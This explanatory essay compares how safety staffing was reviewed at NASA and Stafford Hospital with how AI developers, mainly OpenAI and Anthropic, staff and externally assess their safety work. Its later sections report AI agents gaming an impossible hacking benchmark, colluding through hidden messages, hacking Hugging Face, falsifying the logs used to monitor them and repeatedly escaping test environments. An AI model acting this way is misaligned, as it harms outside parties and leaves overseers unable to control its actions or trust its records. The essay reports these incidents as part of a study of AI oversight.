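Stafford Hospital belonged to the Mid Staffordshire General Hospitals NHS Trust, part of England's public health service. Robert Francis, a barrister, chaired two inquiries into it. The first, which reported in 2010, examined the care patients received between 2005 and early 2009. Witnesses described patients left in soiled bedding or with food and water out of reach. The second, which reported in 2013, examined why the many organisations responsible for overseeing the hospital had not acted sooner.

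The trust was short of money and wanted to become a foundation trust, a status that gave more independence to hospitals that could show they were well run and financially sound. For the 2006–07 financial year it set out to save about £10 million, roughly 8% of its turnover, and cut more than 150 posts, including nursing posts. Francis found that the board had not properly assessed how this would affect patients. Some wards had been short of nurses even before the cuts.

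Helen Moss became director of nursing in December 2006 and began a staffing review of the wards. The results reached the board in early 2008 and showed a shortage equivalent to about 120 full-time nurses. The review was genuine and its findings were unwelcome, but they came more than a year after the cuts. Recruitment then took more time, and Francis criticised the delay.

Outside bodies approved the trust while Moss's review was under way. The Department of Health supported its application for foundation trust status in 2007, and Monitor, the regulator, granted it on 1 February 2008. Monitor concentrated on finances and management, and relied on others to judge the quality of care. The Healthcare Commission, which inspected hospitals, based much of its annual rating on what trusts declared about themselves. Each body could reasonably believe that another was checking the wards. Kraft's team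 had seen the same weakness in NASA's layers of inspection.

There were warning signs by then. In April 2007 the company Dr Foster published figures showing that 27% more of the trust's patients had died in 2005–06 than the national pattern would predict. The trust's managers suspected that poor record-keeping explained the figure. The regional health authority commissioned academics at the University of Birmingham to examine Dr Foster's method, and they found weaknesses in it. But somebody also needed to visit the wards, because a study of the statistic could not show whether patients were getting their meals and medicine.

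The Healthcare Commission opened an investigation in March 2008, weeks after Monitor's approval, and published a damning report a year later. Bereaved relatives had been campaigning since late 2007. Unlike most of the official reviewers, they had seen the shortage of nurses at the bedside.

### Two ways for a good review to fail

The Shuttle review came between two rounds of cuts, early enough to affect the second. It failed because nobody had to act on its warnings and because they appeared below a reassuring main conclusion. A stronger mandate would have helped. At Stafford, the nursing review was clear and the trust accepted its result, but most of the harm had already happened. The hospital mainly needed to have its nurses counted in the same way two years earlier.

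The outside approvals also differed. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had examined staffing in detail, so readers could find the bad news if they read on. Monitor had not tried to count nurses, so its approval contained no such warning. It could have asked the trust for Moss's findings before deciding, which would have had almost no downside, even if it had meant waiting a few weeks.

### What inquiries after a disaster can prove

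People who know the outcome tend to find the warnings clearer than they were at the time. The *Columbia* board reviewed more than 50 earlier reports, as well as every report by the safety panel. With that many reports, someone will nearly always have predicted something like the accident. NASA's managers had also received reports that the programme was safe, and had to choose between those and the warnings without knowing the outcome.

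A disaster is also weak evidence about its cause, so the loss of *Columbia* can't show by itself that the staff cuts were a mistake. If the Shuttle had a failure rate of one in 50 even without the cuts, the chance of losing at least one orbiter in the 88 flights from the return to service in 1988 to *Columbia*'s last would have been about 83%. The 1999–2000 review is better evidence, because McDonald's team documented missing skills and lost inspections without knowing that an accident would follow.

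The same caution applies to Stafford. Francis declined to estimate how many patients had died because of poor care, since the death figures were not a sound basis for an estimate. Moss's count of missing nurses does not depend on such an estimate. But many English hospitals were cutting posts in 2006 to deal with deficits, and most never had a public inquiry. To learn how dangerous such cuts usually are, researchers would have to compare Stafford with hospitals that made similar cuts, including those where patients came to no harm.

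## How AI developers have decided on and reviewed their safety staff

Investigators could study the cuts at NASA and Stafford because both had counted their staff. Outsiders have much less information about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. None is known to have published an independent review of its safety staffing. Some may have commissioned one privately, but a private review can't reassure anyone outside the company.

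The public evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams several times, many of its former employees have spoken out, and a lawsuit put its directors under oath. Less is known about other developers, but that doesn't mean they treat their safety staff better.

### What the companies disclose about headcount

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed AI developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked them to name their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers in each. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number.

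| Company | Safety teams it named | Number of staff it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight subteams and projects, including preparedness and alignment evaluations | None |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | None |
| Google DeepMind | No published answer to this question | None |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | None |
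| xAI | Did not return the survey | None |
| Z.ai | A "Safety Center" | "10+" |

The institute saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It relied on information that was public by early June 2026, so xAI may have had safety staff whom outsiders didn't know about. Disclosure also isn't a good guide to performance. Z.ai got a D- overall from the institute's reviewers, while Anthropic, which gave no number, got the highest grade, a C+.

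Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives an outside estimate of how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. After the companies declined to provide figures, the London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety, about 3% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic, where Glass.ai had found 119 people, said this "materially understates" how many of its staff work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

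Anthropic may well be right that Glass.ai missed some safety staff, since public profiles are often vague and a title like "member of technical staff" doesn't show what someone works on. But Glass.ai also counted people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report software bugs for a reward, so some of its errors made the count too high. The companies could easily settle the matter by publishing a number and saying whom it includes.

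Even an accurate percentage would not show whether a company has enough safety staff, because that depends on how much work those staff have. A safety staff of 100 could be plenty for a company that releases one model a year but far too few for one that releases a model every month. None of these companies has published a calculation of how many safety staff it needs.

### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

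In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into its wider research groups. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covers Leike's resignation. The press soon reported that the team had never received the promised 20%. Computing power matters as much as headcount in this work, because much of the job requires running experiments on large models.

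By August 2024 at least eight more safety researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Departures like these can shrink a team without a proposal for a reviewer to examine, much as Weiss saw decisions build up through small steps. OpenAI has not published how many of these researchers it replaced.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months and made that team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both ended as their leaders left, so OpenAI was deciding whether the work needed its own team just as it lost the people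 best placed to argue for one.

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Chen explained that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

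The next change is disputed. In August the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. The report attracted attention partly because OpenAI's models had just escaped a test environment and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) carries an apology for the original story and reports that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro had left the role of head of preparedness. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

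In both accounts, senior staff each look after one kind of risk, and neither account suggests that OpenAI dismissed people from the team. They differ on whether the people who remain still form a team. OpenAI could resolve this by stating how many people work on preparedness full time and who combines their separate findings into one judgment before a launch. Jain may combine them, but OpenAI's statement establishes only that the research leaders report to her.

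OpenAI has not published a review of staffing needs for any of these changes. If there was no review, the changes can't be examples of a rubber-stamp review, and a company is entitled to reorganise without hiring a consultant. But without a published review, outsiders have only the company's reasons and its critics' objections, and no figures to test either against.

### The case for spreading safety work across teams

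A separate safety team can identify a problem and still have no influence over the engineers building the model. Chen argues that safety staff inside research can shape a model from the start, when changes are easier, instead of objecting just before launch. The Next Web makes the related argument that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. The people who know a model best may also work elsewhere in the company. Many security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams for the same reasons. Anthropic similarly told Mint's columnist that safety there was "not siloed into one function".

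The main objection to OpenAI's merger of its safety and research teams is that safety staff lose independence. An executive responsible for both has to choose between them when they conflict, and may decide before anyone else hears of the conflict. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had a similar worry about the Shuttle contractor's safety inspectors. However, a separate safety team is not fully independent either. OpenAI's two teams already worked for the same chief executive before the merger.

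Spreading the work also makes a shortage harder to see. Suppose a company replaces a safety team of 20 with a rule that 100 engineers will each spend a fifth of their time on safety. On paper, it still has the equivalent of 20 full-time people. If a launch deadline then takes up half of that time, the company has the equivalent of only ten, but no vacancies. To notice the shortage, a reviewer would have to check how the engineers actually spent their hours.

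OpenAI could test Chen's argument. If integration gives safety staff more influence, they should be changing or delaying launches earlier and more often than before July 2026. In the one public episode so far, OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company defines as a critical level. Somebody at OpenAI could therefore still slow a model down, but the company has not said who made the decision, so the episode is weak evidence for either structure.

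### The inquiry into Altman's removal

OpenAI's best-known review is an example of a review that followed a decision, though it did not concern staffing. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later OpenAI decided to rehire him. On 8 December a special committee of the reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened, and in March 2024 the board announced its full confidence in Altman.

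The commitment to Altman clearly came before the review, since he had returned before the committee hired WilmerHale. Reversing it would have meant removing him a second time, after the first attempt had thrown the company into turmoil. The board could still have done so, but only for a very strong reason.

According to the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the previous board led to his removal. It also found that the previous board had acted within its discretion, but quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That is a low bar, because conduct can justify dismissal without requiring it. The new board went much further, concluding that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, were "the right leaders for OpenAI".

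WilmerHale produced no written report. It briefed the committee several times, and OpenAI, which had hired the firm, published a summary of a few paragraphs. Outsiders cannot check whether the summary left out findings less favourable to Altman.

OpenAI defends the inquiry as thorough. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the previous board, and the committee said it had given the firm the resources and authority it needed. Some findings also favoured Altman's opponents. WilmerHale concluded that the previous board's public statement had accurately described its reasons for removing him, a conclusion that a firm that only wanted to please Altman could easily have avoided. Companies also have respectable reasons not to put such findings in writing. Witnesses may speak more freely, and people suing the company could use a written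 report selectively. These are fair reasons to keep a report short or confidential, but they don't make an unwritten report any easier to trust.

WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety or security had not prompted the removal. Because that finding is about the previous directors' motives, it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's safety work was adequate. Nothing in the summary suggests that WilmerHale looked at how many safety staff the company had.

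### The 90-day safety committee

In late May 2024, less than two weeks after the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee. Its first task was to evaluate and develop the company's safety processes over 90 days and then make recommendations to the board (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Altman sat on it with three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman.

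Altman was therefore helping to review processes that he was responsible for as chief executive, and the committee would report to a board that included all four of its members. There was a practical case for including him, since he knew how the company worked and could get its staff to cooperate, but readers could not treat the result as an independent opinion. OpenAI promised to publish the recommendations it adopted but made no such promise about those it rejected.

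The committee started after OpenAI had already moved the Superalignment staff, and its terms of reference covered "processes and safeguards". It could have recommended a new team, but nobody had asked it to assess the decision to close the old one.

Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter now chairs it, and he is the only member of the OpenAI non-profit parent's board who isn't also on the company's board. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release.

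### A committee that has asked for delays

Kolter gave the best evidence that the committee does not just approve decisions already made. In May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who regard OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a loss for the public, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging.

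Kolter testified that his committee had asked for delays, which a committee that would approve anything has no reason to do. He has a reason to present the committee's work well, but he was under oath, and people at OpenAI would know if the delays had never happened. His testimony is much stronger evidence than a company's general assurance that its directors take safety seriously.

Kolter's testimony, as quoted, does not show how demanding the committee is, because it leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. Two formal requests would suggest a strict reviewer if the committee had reviewed five releases, but a fairly relaxed one if it had reviewed fifty. OpenAI's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the delays were short and caused little trouble.

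The committee may also have too little staff support. Its members are part-time directors who depend on what employees tell them, and the advocates found no public evidence that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A shortage of safety staff could therefore weaken the committee's decisions even if every member is willing to say no. The advocates also don't know whether OpenAI told the committee about earlier incidents in which its models escaped their test environments. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, before there was a release for the committee to approve.

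### Three dismissals and two accounts of them

At the start of October 2026 the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had allowed to examine the incident. All three had argued within the company for keeping AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor what the models intend to do.

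On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about a technique that made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff questioned three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom they suspected of being the source. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

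OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement, which does not explain what the breach was.

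The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had once needed that access for recruiting, and had asked IT to remove it.

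The three explanations differ, but that proves little, because three people can break a rule in different ways. The account of Wang's case is more puzzling, because an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which seems to conflict with what Wang says she heard. The company may have objected to something she did with the access, or one of the two accounts may be incomplete.

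OpenAI's silence on the details is consistent with both accounts. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated against critics would have strong reasons not to admit it. But an employer with a good case may also keep quiet to protect the privacy of former staff or avoid a lawsuit. The blog thezvi, which is sceptical of OpenAI, accepts that there could be legal, ethical and practical reasons for the silence.

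The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If so, colleagues who had never criticised the company must have used them too. An outside lawyer with access to the investigation files could check whether OpenAI disciplined them and report the answer without revealing secrets.

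In a letter to OpenAI's leaders, the researchers worried that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and in November it announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors, though some researchers found their access much narrower than promised (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The worst of these fears did not come true, but this doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers.

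The effect on the remaining staff may be much the same whichever account is true. They have seen three outspoken colleagues lose their jobs and don't know exactly what was off limits. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and OpenAI says it encourages such debate. But if he is right, a reviewer who asked OpenAI's safety staff whether their teams had enough people would get less candid answers than before.

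### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with each major model, resigned at about the same time. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He blamed a culture of optimism in which people expect to solve problems as they arise, and urged AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

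Robinson's job gave him a good view of how OpenAI tested its models, and he criticised it under his own name. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of safety staff. Those who stayed may think the company is careful enough, or that they can do more good inside. His complaint is also mainly about pace. More staff would help if launches came too fast for the current team to test properly, but perhaps not if managers would ignore the results.

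### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and discouraged employees from speaking up. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint includes the company's admission that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta blamed a company culture that he said put growth and fast development ahead of safety.

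These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their own systems broke into places they shouldn't have. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure of 80 covers losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

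The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation. The state can win without proving that OpenAI had too few safety staff. But if the case goes ahead, it could demand internal documents, which might show whether anyone at OpenAI had asked for more people and what the answer was. Court records of this kind revealed the order of events in the dispute over the census question.

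### What the law requires on safety resources

Neither Europe nor California sets a minimum number of safety staff. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule on staffing. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to giving the people responsible for managing the most serious risks resources appropriate to the level of risk, including staff, money, information and computing power. The company's management must oversee this. "Appropriate" leaves much to judgment, but a regulator could ask a signatory how it decided that its team was large enough. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

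California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law doesn't specify the staffing or budget for it. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger. A company that breaks its framework can face penalties, which gives it a reason to promise less.

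In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, while keeping its older and more demanding Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework makes an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Not For Private Gain lists this among the commitments missing from the newer framework. OpenAI may still follow both, but if Not For Private Gain is right, the company could take that job away from the group without breaking the newer framework, which is the one that carries legal penalties.

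A more specific duty applies only to OpenAI. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure in October 2025, they required the company to give its non-profit parent the staff and resources the non-profit reasonably needs for its mission, at no cost. The safety committee belongs to the non-profit, so this should cover the committee's staff too. The detailed agreement is not public. The advocates rate OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" because they can find nobody employed to support the committee, although the company may be lending it staff without saying so publicly. The attorneys general also required OpenAI to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and the advocates have asked the company to include how many people work for the committee.

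## The terms on which outsiders assess AI developers

In June 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a note at the top, METR disclosed that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Such terms matter even if the company never enforces them, because they determine whether an assessor could have told the public about damaging findings.

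METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential material. The review did not change METR's conclusions or tone, and METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that was now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". There is no sign that OpenAI used this right. Still, an informal understanding protects an assessor least when a finding would be most damaging to the company, because the company then has the most reason to enforce the contract.

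OpenAI had already published extracts from its contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One extract requires assessors to get written approval before publishing, and defines confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and the assessor's own work based on them. OpenAI wrote that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, offers to pay all its assessors, and never makes payment depend on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but assessors who hope to be invited back still have a reason to do so.

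OpenAI had accepted less control over an outside report a month earlier. In May, METR published a report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in it but, according to METR, had no editorial control.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented outside investigation of an AI developer followed the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Some exercises were accidentally impossible to solve. Agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, and many went on to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's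 *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. The original plan was two days on site at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request data, but could not search the company's systems themselves. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

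The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, whereas reporters had at first assumed they were trying to steal the answers to the test. They also found that agents had worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, which the company relies on to monitor its models. Agents had done this on a small scale in about 7% of the records examined.

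The scope gave the investigators much less chance to find fault with OpenAI. The company set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added one, on whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour, which is a fair question, though the answer could also shift some blame away from the company. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of its own investigation and planned fixes. It also left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training, both of which METR had said such an investigation should cover in a view it published the day before agreeing to the terms.

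OpenAI said it chose the dates because a model first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The records supported the second date, but checking the first was out of scope. By OpenAI's account, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on compromising its systems after 13 July. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the company did not hide these events, and its own report covered the full two months, though in less depth than METR covered its period. But the investigation did not let outsiders check OpenAI's account of events outside those dates.

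OpenAI handled the evidence better than it handled the scope of the investigation. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one to check how much was missing. OpenAI probably would not have allowed the third visit if it had been determined to control the result.

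Even if all three investigators had worked all six days, each would have had about 70 transcripts a day to read, most of them extremely long. They left much of the reading to AI agents, often using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Wijk told reporters that this analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning.

### Edits and redactions

The investigators got OpenAI to agree at the outset that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, the investigators' private report included more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them quote only 30 publicly, so they paraphrased some of the others. A statement at the top of the public report says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

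METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It said it had not changed tone in this way in June. Like the British academics who compromised over their drafts, the investigators stood by their substantive findings. But they acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. METR had refused payment but still depended on OpenAI for access.

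The investigators were able to write about all this. METR and Redwood had less freedom in a separate exercise between 21 July and 11 August, when each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that the company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose any redactions.

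Silent redaction makes a favourable report less informative. In the first example, a careful reviewer's approval meant a 92% chance that the plan was sound. If the commissioner secretly removes half of that reviewer's objections, so that those reports read as approvals, the chance falls to 79%. A sentence saying that the company had removed something important would warn readers without revealing any secrets.

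### Two pledges in September

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down and proposed embedded assessors as a first step. These are outside evaluators who work inside a developer for a period with access to non-public material. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same employee-level access, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

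The companies initially offered less generous terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. The companies worried that assessors might carry trade secrets to competitors, a reasonable fear when the same few organisations assess all of them. One proposal would have barred anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

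Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve full texts, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer's monitoring exercise had not met that standard.

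At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for independent assessments. The accord gives no clear instructions for conducting them, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access and protection of assessors from retaliation. Until someone writes rules for these assessments, each company can negotiate its own.

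### What Anthropic has done since

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff could share information with them as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot veto publication" but could require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents.

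METR is the only outside assessor with employee-level access to Anthropic, which sorts its assessors into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Assessors in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

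Anthropic requires its assessors to have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that a barrier also keeps METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects from seeing the METR team's work. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which can't refuse its examiners, Anthropic invited METR in.

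The security consultant Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," adding that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Six people with good access could still investigate a few important questions thoroughly, but they would have to choose which ones, and their silence on the rest would not mean approval.

Anthropic has let METR publish unwelcome conclusions under other arrangements. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also said that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The November report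 was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

In the November report, METR reached a conclusion even though Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR published a table of which key evidence it could and could not discuss, but wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, and outsiders cannot use the missing evidence to narrow that range.

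Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also said that this work began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The narrower redaction rules announced in October may therefore work better, but much depends on the categories, since Anthropic regards information about training and computing power as commercially sensitive.

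### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, with Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and with Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. OpenAI said the four organisations would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needed. The table draws on the announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, as thezvi and Mother Jones report them.

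| Assessor | Scope | Length | Whom it may speak to | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None reported | Undefined "agreed access" | No detailed terms reported |
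| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | None reported | Undefined "deep access" | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published along the way |

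METR's assessment covers a single run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment was "less expansive" than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The two sides have provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

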